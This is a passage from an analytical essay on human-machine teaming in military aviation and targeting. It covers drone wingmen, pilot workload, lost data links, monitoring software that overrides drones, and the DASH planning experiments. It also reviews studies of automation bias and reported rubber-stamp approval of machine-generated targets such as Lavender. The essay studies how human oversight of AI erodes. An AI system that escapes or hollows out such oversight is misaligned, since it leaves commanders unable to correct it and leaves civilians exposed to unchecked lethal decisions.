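The two kinds of control conflict when the pilot most needs help. Software is likely to go wrong in a confusing situation, so the pilot ought to supervise it closely. But confusion also gives the pilot more to do, which is a reason to hand more over to the software. Penney wants pilots to be able to move between the two kinds of control during a mission. That is sensible, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because a pilot can switch to close supervision only if they have attention to spare.

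Penney also wants drones to do more than acknowledge instructions and execute them blindly. Her model is an experienced human wingman, who may suggest a different plan, reply "unable" and explain why, or tell the leader to break right because an enemy is moving into position behind. In her account, the leader can always override a wingman's direction. A drone built this way could help direct a fight for a few seconds, and its "unable" might be final if it had too little fuel to obey, but it would have no lasting authority over the pilot.

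### When the link fails

Orders to an uncrewed aircraft depend on a data link, which an enemy will want to jam. Jamming can leave no one in control of the aircraft. Penney therefore includes lost communications in the definition of "assured control", which is confidence that a drone will respond appropriately to human command and intent even "when connectivity is contested".

Pilots flying in formation prepare for periods without communication by making agreements they call "contracts". A pilot might rock the aircraft's wings to signal that the others should rejoin, or everyone might switch to another plan at an exact time. The agreed mission, rules of engagement and briefing still limit what each pilot does. Penney recommends similar contracts for drones, adapted to the limits of their software. If the link fails, the pilot controls the drone only through instructions given beforehand, much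 like the two-minute script of the screening drone discussed earlier. The pilot has started the drone and can partly predict what it will do, but can't redirect it.

Shield AI (2026) says its Hivemind software does more than follow a script, claiming that it "understands commander intent" and continues to adapt when the data link is lost. This is a vendor's description of its own product, and a flight over the Mojave Desert is a much easier setting than a war. If the software works as described, it would make the drone more useful when communications fail, but it would also widen the range of things the drone might do while nobody could stop it.

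Weapons make the problem more serious. One possible rule is that a drone may fire only with an approval sent just before launch, so that losing the link also prevents further shots. Another is that an approval stays valid once given. Suppose a pilot approves a target at noon, the link fails at 12:01 and the drone gets within range at 12:03. By then the pilot has learned that the target is friendly. Under the second rule, the drone can still fire and the pilot cannot cancel the approval. A person made the decision to fire, as Air Force policy requires, but the stated policy does not specify how long that approval lasts.

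Pilots can't supervise everything even with a good link, so Penney also proposes separate software to monitor the software flying the mission. It would look for faults and signs of tampering, report them, and in severe cases override the mission software and send the drone home. The monitoring software could stop a drone that its pilot wanted to keep using. Ordinary safety devices similarly shut down overheating engines, and nobody regards them as their operators' equals. It matters more that the pilot knows in advance what will trigger the override.

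### How many drones one pilot can manage

Roboticists estimate how many machines one person can manage with a quantity called fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed the idea in the early 2000s. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to check it and give it new instructions. Then

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

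The division gives the number of other machines the person can attend to while the first works unattended, and adding 1 counts the first machine.

In an invented example, a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the pilot's attention. During those 60 seconds the pilot can attend to four others, so the fan-out, the number of drones one pilot can manage, is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. Now suppose the enemy does something unexpected. Each drone can work alone for only 20 seconds, and the pilot needs 20 seconds to understand its situation and redirect it. The fan-out falls to 20 ÷ 20 + 1 = 2. A pilot who took off with five drones still has the authority to command all five but can now properly manage only two.

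The formula is optimistic because it assumes that machines need attention one at a time and that the operator has nothing else to do. In a fight, several machines may need attention at once, so later researchers, including Mary Cummings, added waiting time. A fighter pilot also has to fly the fighter, watch for threats and use its weapons. If only half the pilot's attention is available for the drones, the fan-out falls by half, from five drones in the calm case to two and a half.

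Trevithick notes that people have suggested pairing each crewed fighter with three to eight drones. Suppose again that each drone needs 15 seconds of attention and that the pilot can spare half their time. With three drones, each would have to operate alone for 75 seconds at a time. With eight, each would have to do so for 225 seconds, or nearly four minutes. Two aircraft flying towards each other at about the speed of sound, roughly 300 metres per second each, would close 135 kilometres in that time. On these assumptions, a pilot could manage eight drones only if the drones handled most of an engagement by themselves.

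Experience in the cockpit suggests that the attention each drone needs is an obstacle. Michael Atwood of General Atomics flew with one of the control tablets and found that "it was really hard to fly the airplane" while thinking about another aircraft, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. The then head of Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division said tablets might be the fastest way to start experimenting but not the final arrangement. In *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen*, Sampson (2026) reported from a July air show that BAE Systems is trying a helmet display instead.

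On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference that operators in general already faced a "massive cognitive load". He warned that in future combat with the drones "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He proposed making a complicated battle simple for the user, as a phone hides its electronics behind a touchscreen, until a lethal decision becomes "largely intuitive". This would shorten interaction time, but a simple display must also leave out information, which creates the same risk as the warship's filtered radar screen.

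Better software might lengthen neglect time, and a pilot could also give one order to a whole formation. In the British ministry's trials, operators controlled 80 or more drones as a single swarm. Group orders give the pilot less precise control, however, and there may be no quick way to hold back one drone that has picked up the wrong aircraft. Penney expects pilots who distrust the drones to micromanage them and overload themselves, while pilots who trust them too much may accept behaviour that endangers the mission.

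Suppose, with invented numbers, that three drones each report a target and that all three targets will be out of reach in 20 seconds. The pilot needs 15 seconds to check one properly, which leaves 5 seconds for the other two. The pilot can let them go or approve them with barely a look. If the pilot approves them, the flight record will show three human decisions, although only one involved much judgement.

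The default determines what happens when a pilot runs out of time to review two shots. Drones that need approval don't fire, while drones that may fire unless vetoed launch two missiles at targets the pilot hasn't checked. The Air Force's rule requires approval, so a drone should hold its fire when time runs out. This means losing opportunities to attack, and commanders who find that loss too great in a war will be tempted to loosen the limits within which the drones may act.

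### An inequality stated openly

The tests support the critics on the first half of the third premise. People set the mission and can retask the drone, and only they may decide to release a weapon. The drone's software controls much of what happens in between, but it can't require the pilot to accept a task.

Defenders can agree with all of this and reply that the inequality is the purpose of the design. The Air Force says publicly that it wants aircraft that carry out a pilot's orders, so readers can easily find out who is supposed to be in charge despite the word "collaborative". In its July release, it calls human oversight "a foundational principle" of the programme, and Military Times describes pilots who delegate tasks "while retaining command authority". The sporting comparison also fits, since a quarterback calls the plays and is still on the team. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance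 Fires Its First Missile*, reported that the Air Force's announcement of the shot again stressed that earlier tests had checked whether the drone executed operator commands precisely.

This reply refutes the charge that the Air Force hides who has formal authority, but it is less convincing on practical control. The problem is the official assurance, not the word "collaborative". According to the July release, a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". That can't be literally true of a drone whose link has failed, and it means little for the fourth and fifth drones of a pilot who has time for only two. Cropsey's warning shows that the service discusses the workload problem openly. But someone who heard only the official assurance would overestimate the pilot's power over the machine. Critics of words like "teammate" have a different complaint, which is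 that such words make the machine sound too much like an equal.

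## Decision: who chooses when the machine proposes

A commander who can switch off a planning program at any moment has full control over it, but may still decide very little if the program drew up every plan the commander can choose from. The critics' third premise also says that people and machines share unequally in deciding, and that claim needs a separate test. Planning and targeting software is a better test case than drones because it affects the battle only through people's decisions.

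Deciding involves at least four activities. Suppose an enemy radar stands close to the route that a group of bombers will fly at dawn.

- Framing the problem means settling what the question is. It could be how to destroy the radar, or how to get the bombers past it.
- Generating options means working out possible answers, such as a missile strike, jamming, a longer route or a day's delay.
- Choosing means comparing the options and picking one.
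- Approving means that someone with the authority to do so accepts the choice, and the order goes out.

A person can approve a plan without having taken any other part in the decision. They can refuse a bad plan but can't pick a better one that nobody drew up. If the staff ask only how to destroy the radar, for example, the commander will never see the option of taking a longer route around it.

### Three experiments in Las Vegas

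Since April 2025 the US Air Force has tested software for parts of this work in a series of experiments called DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The users are battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a radar aircraft or a ground station. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force has divided the process of command into 52 choices. Each of the 2025 experiments focused on one of them.

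DASH-1 dealt with working out what to do about a target or other object of interest. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* describes this as determining which actions are "possible, permissible and desirable". Software can often calculate what is possible from fuel, range and time, but what is permissible or desirable depends on law, orders and aims. A tool that sorts actions by all three has therefore begun to help define the problem.

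DASH-2, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six companies and a team of military programmers took part. Their software produced a ranked list of weapons for each task, often with reasons, and a battle manager picked from it. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software produced its recommendations in less than ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than people working alone, and was about as accurate as they were. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

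Other officials gave different figures. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the experiments, said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three (The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). By those figures the software was 120 times faster, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times faster. Ten options against three is also far short of a thirtyfold increase. The officials were probably counting different things. They agree that the software was much faster, but the exact multiples don't deserve much weight.

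General Claude also said the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of software that matched an infrared weapon to a target without accounting for cloud cover. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, though Ohlund said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. The programmers had been working for only two weeks.

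The number of options affects who does the choosing. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. At 20 problems an hour, a battle manager has three minutes for each problem, or 0.6 seconds per option if they try to look at them all. The manager therefore has to rely on the software's ranking and pick from the top of the list. If the manager considers three options, the software has already filtered out the other 297, based on a programmer's version of what the commander wants.

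DASH-3 followed in the autumn of 2025, with American, Canadian and British operators. This time the software had to produce courses of action, worked-out plans offered to a commander as options. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a Navy ship that was adrift. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, the software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard. Later reports repeated this result more than any other.

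Ohlund added several cautions in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people tended to forget it under pressure. The company behind the 97 percent score had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. None of the six companies' tools was ready for real operations, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

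### A team or two competitors

Although the experiment has "teaming" in its name, the figures of 97 percent and 48 percent compare software alone with people alone. As with the chess teams, measuring a team takes three scores: people alone, software alone and both together. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, in their review *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), use "synergy" only when the combination beats both of the others. Suppose that 70 percent of the plans battle managers produced with the best DASH-3 tool had been viable. That would have been a large improvement on 48 percent, but the Air Force would still have got better plans from the software alone. The published DASH-3 figures don't include a score for people and software together.

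Even as a contest between people and machines, the comparison is uneven because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. Comparing the average tool with the average crew would be fairer. Most real staffs also include specialists in fields such as electronic warfare and wouldn't leave such a problem to a newcomer.

The earlier experiments came closer to testing a team. ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* reports that the same battle managers in DASH-1 worked first without the tools and then with them. DASH-2 ended with a comparison between people alone and people with machines. But the figures officials published from DASH-2 mostly describe the software's output rather than the crews' final choices. People also tend to do better at a task the second time, so a design that always adds the tool second makes it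 look more helpful than it is.

The operators' comments are better evidence of teamwork than the headline numbers. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that some of the outputs in DASH-3 were "about 80% solutions", which gave the crew a starting point. A crew that corrects a draft has a real share in the finished plan. The software can also suggest options that an operator might not think of. In DASH-2, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that when he needed sensors on something, he automatically thought of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger.

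Mucheberger also said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Someone who wouldn't have thought of the satellite may not notice when it is the wrong choice, which is a problem for the idea that a person checks the machine's work. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, argued in an essay for the Modern War Institute that people defer to software because of its "expert power", as they would to a specialist. He thinks operators rarely have enough expertise to audit its output.

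### From single tools to a finished menu

The 2026 experiments linked the separate tools. In May, six companies and a military team took part in MASH. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes three tools used in sequence. The first recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked the weapons for doing it, and the third added whatever support the mission needed. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and with the tool they could complete five or six in that time.

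This measures people and software together, but only their speed, and it is one officer's impression after a week of practice. The data analysis was unfinished when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported on the experiment in July. Another DASH that month compared runs with and without the companies' software. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures for it, but quotes Ohlund on a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would make a score like 97 percent harder to interpret, because experts could disagree about which plans were good.

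Linking the tools involves software in more of the decision. In DASH-2, the crew already knew what it wanted to do to the target, and the software only looked for ways to do it. In a chain like the one in MASH, a poor recommendation about what to do passes to the tool that picks the weapon and then to the tool that adds the tankers and jammers. Unless someone checks between the steps, the commander receives a polished plan based on that poor recommendation.

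Ohlund compares the software to a staff officer who prepares options for a general. He wants computers to consider every possible effect and present "the highest quality menu of decisions to the right commander". This comparison helps defenders of the vocabulary, because generals have always chosen from options that other people prepared, and nobody concludes that the staff are in command. A good staff can also widen a general's choice by finding options the general would have missed.

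The comparison leaves out some of what protects a general from a bad staff. Officers from intelligence, logistics and law argue with one another before they present the options, and the general can often tell from a briefer's hesitation that an option is weak. Software could supply part of this protection, since current language models can explain and criticise a plan. But a commander would have to ask for the objections, and the experiments have mainly rewarded speed.

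Ohlund also describes the change with the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop", but he gives "on the loop" an unusual meaning. Normally, a person on the loop can only step in to stop the machine. In Ohlund's version, the computer makes the recommendations and does the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing" for a person who "will then just make some final decisions". This person still gives approval but no longer generates options and does little of the choosing. In the same SIGNAL Media article, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who then commanded the unit that hosts the experiments, says that a human will always be the final decision-maker. Finney is talking about approval, so his statement is consistent with Ohlund's.

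### Centaur against minotaur

Some critics expect machines to take over more than the preparation. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, published by the US Army War College, argue that AI will direct the people in many future teams. They offer the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body, as an alternative to Scharre's centaur.

Their argument starts from the fact that AI has mastered many tasks that people find intellectually hard, while robots still struggle with things a child can do, such as handling unfamiliar objects or crossing rough ground. In an Amazon warehouse, software decides what to fetch and from where, and people do the lifting. Sparrow and Henschke expect the same division of work on land and at sea, where crews load weapons, service engines and clear buildings. They make an exception for the air, where machines can move about fairly easily,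 so drone wingmen under a pilot's orders are not evidence against their argument.

Scharre argued for the centaur because AI copes badly with complex and unexpected situations and can't exercise the moral judgement that war demands. Sparrow and Henschke reply that the setting often makes this judgement easy, because in some battles every enemy submarine or tank is a lawful target, and software can tell a tank from a bus. Their reply holds for some battles at sea or in a desert, but not for a town where fighters and residents look alike.

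Because an army that takes longer to decide will lose, and slow or mistaken identification kills its own soldiers, Sparrow and Henschke conclude that commanders will often have a moral duty to let the better-informed machine direct people. In the 2016 article they were answering, Scharre had already accepted that the centaur works poorly when events move faster than a person can react or when communications fail. He still wanted people to serve as moral agents and as a fail-safe against errors that a machine would repeat at great speed. As machines get faster, this fail-safe becomes more important but also harder to provide.

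Sparrow and Henschke then explain how advice could turn into command without anyone ordering the change. Their explanation relies on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that should cast doubt on it. A soldier whose headset marks a figure as a threat is unlikely to disagree, and disagreeing may endanger the rest of the squad. Over time, they write, the advice will acquire the "psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders".

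Sparrow and Henschke disagree with Scharre about the Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system, an existing radar-guided gun. It can select and hit incoming shells by itself, but US doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to protect friendly aircraft. Scharre treats this as a model centaur. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that it is really a minotaur, because the person is unlikely to contradict the machine. Counting how often operators refuse, and how often they are right to, would test this, but neither side offers such a count.

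The last premise is that armies with minotaurs will beat armies with centaurs, so others will have to copy them. This is a forecast, and Sparrow and Henschke admit that an AI general isn't yet feasible, partly because simulations represent weapons and terrain too poorly to train one. They also call their contrast between minotaurs and centaurs "overdrawn". A squad that takes directions from an AI may have a human officer above it, so the same force can look like a minotaur to the squad and a centaur to the officer.

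DASH supports the start of this argument much more strongly than the later steps. In a planning task, at least one program did much better than trained people at the intellectual work that supporters of the centaur model had expected people to keep. But the programs depended on people to write the brief and prepare the data, missed something as ordinary as cloud, and had no authority over anyone. Most of the operators' remarks describe a useful draft rather than an order.

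The aircrews who would have to fly such a plan are in a different position from the battle manager. Suppose software proposes a strike and a commander approves it after half a minute. To the pilot, it is a lawful order from a human superior, even though a program worked out the route, weapon and timing. The pilot can't tell how much thought the commander gave it. This arrangement is closer to Sparrow and Henschke's minotaur than an AI general is, and a force can end up with it without dropping any formal rule about human approval.

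### Experiments on giving way

Human approval is a safeguard only to the extent that people reject a machine's advice when they should. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this with a simulated drone strike in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images, one after another, for 650 milliseconds each. Each image carried a symbol marking it as containing enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before firing a missile or withdrawing.

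The robot disagreed with participants at random, half the time. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases in which it disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent, little better than chance. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed in 67.3 percent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. Participants still changed their minds 65.1 percent of the time when a machine stated its opinion only in a text box.

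The participants weren't simply obedient, though these figures look alarming. In the first experiment, people who gave way had started out 49 percent confident on average, compared with 66 percent for people who held firm. Giving way makes sense for someone who is guessing and thinks the adviser is better at the task, and participants in the second experiment generally did think the adviser was better. They couldn't discover their mistakes because nobody told them which answers were right. Many real operators are in the same position, since the truth about a target may emerge weeks later or never.

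Holbrook and colleagues say their task doesn't resemble real military procedures, and they recommend testing people with relevant expertise. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show whether people defer more to a machine than to a colleague.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as a team member, either a human analyst or an algorithm, whose training was either extensive or still under way.

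People switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This seems much lower than the rates in the drone experiments, but it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. If the adviser disagreed about half the time and people hardly ever abandoned an answer it supported, they switched in roughly 46 percent of disagreements. They switched most often for a human when the adviser was well trained, but more often for an algorithm when it was still in training. People therefore don't always defer more to machines, but they seem readier to excuse incomplete training in a machine than in a human analyst.

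The predicted chance of switching answers on an algorithm's advice also varied with knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 percent among people with the least, peaked at 25 percent among those with a little more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know just enough to think they understand the system. The lower rate among the most knowledgeable gives some support to training operators, but the study did not assign people to learn about AI, so the most knowledgeable may have differed in other ways. Switching was also not always an error, since half the advice was right.

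*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* covers a much wider range of tasks, most of them civilian. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI tended to improve the result when people outperformed it, presumably because they could tell when to use it, but adding people tended to make the result worse when the AI was the stronger of the two.

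If that pattern held for DASH-3, a battle manager who freely edited the best program's plans would lower their average quality. That would weaken the argument that human approval leads to better plans. A stronger defence is that the score leaves out things that only a person may know or answer for, such as a ceasefire that began ten minutes ago. The approver would then have a narrower job than checking every calculation, and might do it better. The experiments in the review date from before mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about current language models, which can discuss a plan as well as propose one.

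People seem to react differently to moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study published in November 2025, participants received advice on a military dilemma from either a robot or a human. No participant reported blindly following the robot. One wrote that a computer program "does not know moral correctness", and another found it useful for intelligence but not for advice. These self-reports may understate how much the advice influenced participants.

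The two kinds of result are compatible if people trust machines on factual questions but distrust them on moral ones. Military software usually presents its answers as factual. Labelling a man a combatant is a judgement with moral and legal consequences, but a program that does so presents it as a fact, so people may resist it less than they would a robot that recommends killing him.

Some operators also trust machines too little. The War Zone mentions a test from several years ago in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (September 2026) reported that the Air Force would need new doctrine, training and permissions to make leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents. Comfort alone is a questionable goal, because people who accept all of a machine's advice may feel as comfortable as people who accept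 only good advice.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether crews review plans carefully either. If 97 of every 100 plans are good, a careful reviewer will approve about 97 and a careless one will approve all 100. The Air Force could measure this difference by slipping plausible but faulty plans into an experiment and counting how many the crews catch, at different speeds and with different amounts of training. The published DASH results don't include such a test.

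### Review times in Gaza

The best-known claim about hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call that the army had used Lavender to mark Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His report relied on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people.

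One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". By his account, the main check was whether the person was male, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. The officers said the army had approved general use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample and finding the system about 90 percent accurate. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through 37,000 names in about five working weeks. If the system was 90 percent accurate across that list, about 3,700 names were wrong, and checking whether the target was male could catch very few of them.

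The Israeli military denied this description. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

The dispute is partly about what Lavender is and partly about how people used it. Officers could have spent 20 seconds on each name even if the rules required independent examination, so the military's denial doesn't by itself refute the testimony about practice. But the testimony is anonymous, and a few officers can't show how every unit worked. Logs of how long each review took and how many names the reviewers rejected would do much to settle the dispute, but neither the report nor the military's reply included any.

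If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved each target but did almost none of the choosing. Superiors could produce that result by treating Lavender's list as already checked and demanding a steady supply of targets, even if nobody regarded the system as a colleague.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The closest American counterpart is Project Maven, which has grown into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines many sources of data and supports targeting. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described its use by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps aimed to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Probasco reported that about 20 people could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people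 made 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That figure is calculated from the corps's goal rather than measured, and dismissing an obvious mistake may take only a moment.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that algorithms had helped find targets for strikes there that month. She said that a person checked every step involving AI at the end. Her statement makes clear that people approve the results, but not how long they take or how often they disagree with the algorithms.

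Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. They conclude that AI is now "at the heart of American warfighting". A language model can summarise reports and draft reasons as well as detect a vehicle in an image, so it can help make the case for a target as well as find it. A reviewer who reads the model's summary may then be checking the model's proposal against its own account of the evidence.

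The most specific public figures on speed from that war concern a different task, warning aircraft of Iranian threats. In May 2026 Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told the Senate that his staff had used AI for this since the first day. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports that the tool converted top-secret intelligence to a lower classification and sent it to cockpits in two or three seconds, which had taken people 20 to 30 minutes. Conley said this put "humans on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time".

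The tool passed on warnings, so this is not evidence that people reviewed strikes in three seconds. A late warning can get a crew killed, while a false one may waste only some time and fuel, so there is a good case for letting the software act first. But releasing secret information is also a decision, and a person used to make it each time. A command now says openly that it moved people out of that process because they were too slow.

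### Unequal in both directions

The evidence about control and decision together shows that the third premise is true, because people and machines don't have equal shares. But each has the larger share in some parts of decision-making, which the critics' wording tends to obscure. People keep the authority to approve, by rule in the US Air Force and by stated policy in the Israeli military. Wherever such tools are in use, software generates most of the options, and a growing part of the choice depends on how it ranks them. People still do most of the framing, though the tools in DASH-1 and MASH have begun to do some of it.

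Kropp and Renner's objection that joint action leaves no separate shares to compare is weak here, because the Air Force itself divides command into 52 choices and uses the list to settle which should go to people and which to machines. The shares are harder to measure because they affect one another. For example, a machine's ranking of the options changes what a person is likely to pick. But if software drafts a plan and a captain corrects it, investigators could still trace parts of the plan to each.

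This result only partly supports the critics' argument. Their complaint that "teaming" overstates the machine's role makes sense for a drone under a pilot's orders, because the pilot decides and the drone carries out the decision. With planning software, the term may instead exaggerate the person's role. A battle manager who has three minutes to choose from the top three of 300 ranked plans has full authority but plays only a small part in the decision.

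## Agency spread across a network

A decision that a battle manager makes with a planning program involves more than those two parties. The program ranks plans by priorities that an officer wrote down and a programmer turned into numbers, using data that somebody else cleaned. The manager may in turn have learned what a good plan looks like by working with that program. So when the manager picks the top-ranked plan, it is hard to tell where the program's contribution ends and the human one begins, or which human deserves the credit.

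Kropp and Renner concluded that joint action cannot be divided into separate shares. A milder objection is that, although people can compare influences, "the human" and "the machine" are not fully formed parties before they start working together. On this view, called distributed agency, the capacity to act arises from the interaction of people and machines and belongs to neither alone. Asking whether the operator and the machine are equal partners would then leave out most of what matters.

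### Why "agency" and not "control"

Ingvild Bode, who studies international relations, applies this view to armed forces in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. She uses "agency" to mean the capacity to make choices and act. From actor-network theory she takes the idea that agency lies in the relations among everything that takes part in a process, human or not. This idea goes further than symmetry of method, which concerns only the researcher's vocabulary.

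The debate over autonomous weapons has mostly used the word "control", which at first meant control over the final step, the release of force. Bode thinks this is too narrow. A law can require a person at that step without ensuring that the person has the time or skill to do more than click. Focusing on the final step also draws attention away from earlier ones, such as preparing the data. "Control" suggests that influence runs only from the person to the machine, but software that sorts and recommends also changes what people notice. Suppose a program searches millions of phone records and finds two men who call each other every night. No analyst could have found them unaided, but the program doesn't supply the context, such as whether the men are brothers.

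According to Bode, American and British military texts mostly assume a hierarchy in which people use machines and benefit from them, and they divide the work by listing what each does better. Engineers have long criticised such lists because handing one task to a machine changes the tasks that remain. Someone who no longer steers, for example, has to watch instead, which people do badly for long periods. Critics of team language start from the premise that it makes machines sound like equals. Bode objects to nearly the opposite, that the same kind of text puts people so neatly above machines. Bode's description is closer to what the texts state.

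Bode places working practices on a spectrum from more human agency to more machine agency. Software that displays reports, software that predicts where an enemy unit will go and software that recommends a strike may belong at different points. She suggests that a shift towards machine agency may matter less in processing data than in nominating targets. She wants armed forces to map their practices on the spectrum, track how those practices shift, decide which shifts are acceptable and write guidelines accordingly. The US Air Force's list of 52 choices in command would be a convenient place to start.

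The spectrum fits poorly with the theory, though, because its two ends treat human and machine as separate parties again. Bode says that machine agency is never really separate from people, since people design the software and label its data, and she treats the contrast between human and machine as a simplified starting point. That defence is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal, because anyone who wants to know whether a practice has moved too far toward one end still has to ask what the people in it can do.

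Bode sees a risk that agency will shift towards the machine during operations. Automation bias, the growing volume of data and the wish to fight at machine speed all contribute. Several people and programs also work at once, and one program's output may be another's input, so small effects can add up to a result nobody chose. The law of war addresses people, requiring attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions and weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. If a program's output has shaped the reasons for an attack, it becomes harder to show beforehand that a person made those judgements, and harder for a prosecutor to establish afterwards who did.

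### AI in the crewed aircraft

Christoph Ernst, a media scholar at the University of Bonn, reaches a related conclusion in his chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, which studies what armed forces and manufacturers promise about future war. His sources include an Airbus flyer, a German defence consortium's website and a magazine for public officials. According to the magazine, crewed aircraft should do more of the work as tasks become more complex, and uncrewed aircraft should do more as tasks become more dangerous. This makes it sound as though people do the thinking in the crewed aircraft while AI runs the uncrewed ones.

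Ernst objects that the combat cloud serves both sets. Airbus advertises that its cloud uses learning software to turn data into "actionable information", and that information also reaches crewed aircraft. A pilot might see a contact that software found in another aircraft's radar data, identified and marked as urgent. If the pilot attacks it, a human has made the decision and no autonomous weapon is involved, yet AI selected much of what the pilot knew. For Ernst, the main problem is therefore that more and more of what people do in war depends on automated information systems, rather than that a machine could kill without human control. He wants anyone studying autonomy to examine the network before the individual weapon.

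He compares this picture with the one that promoters of network-centric warfare drew about twenty years earlier. The table paraphrases part of his comparison.

| | Around 2000 | Around 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical model | The early internet | The "internet of things", in which objects exchange data |
| What the network makes possible | Human decisions | Machine autonomy |
| Information | Superior information for people, as a goal | Information produced with AI, as the basis of operations |
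| Coordination | Synchronizing different units | Crewed-uncrewed teaming |
| The network itself | Something to build | An autonomous entity that fights |
| People | Decide faster with the network's help | Contribute their skills to the network |

The last row is the most relevant to partnership. In the later picture, a pilot is one of the things a fighting network uses, rather than the machine's master or partner. The consortium's website describes highly automated networks that track and attack enemy air-defence networks. It then adds that humans must be part of the decision-making, an addition Ernst calls almost a reflex.

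All of this is evidence about how firms advertise automation, which they have reason to exaggerate. The thesis that autonomy is an effect of the network also doesn't fit every weapon. The Harpy can find a radar and dive on it without a network, and designers often give a drone more autonomy so that it can carry on when its link fails, so in those cases autonomy replaces the network. Ernst's argument about information is stronger, because any pilot who relies on a shared display depends on the software that filtered it. The degree of dependence varies by aircraft, since a pilot who can check a contact with the fighter's own radar relies less on the cloud.

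### An ethical demonstrator

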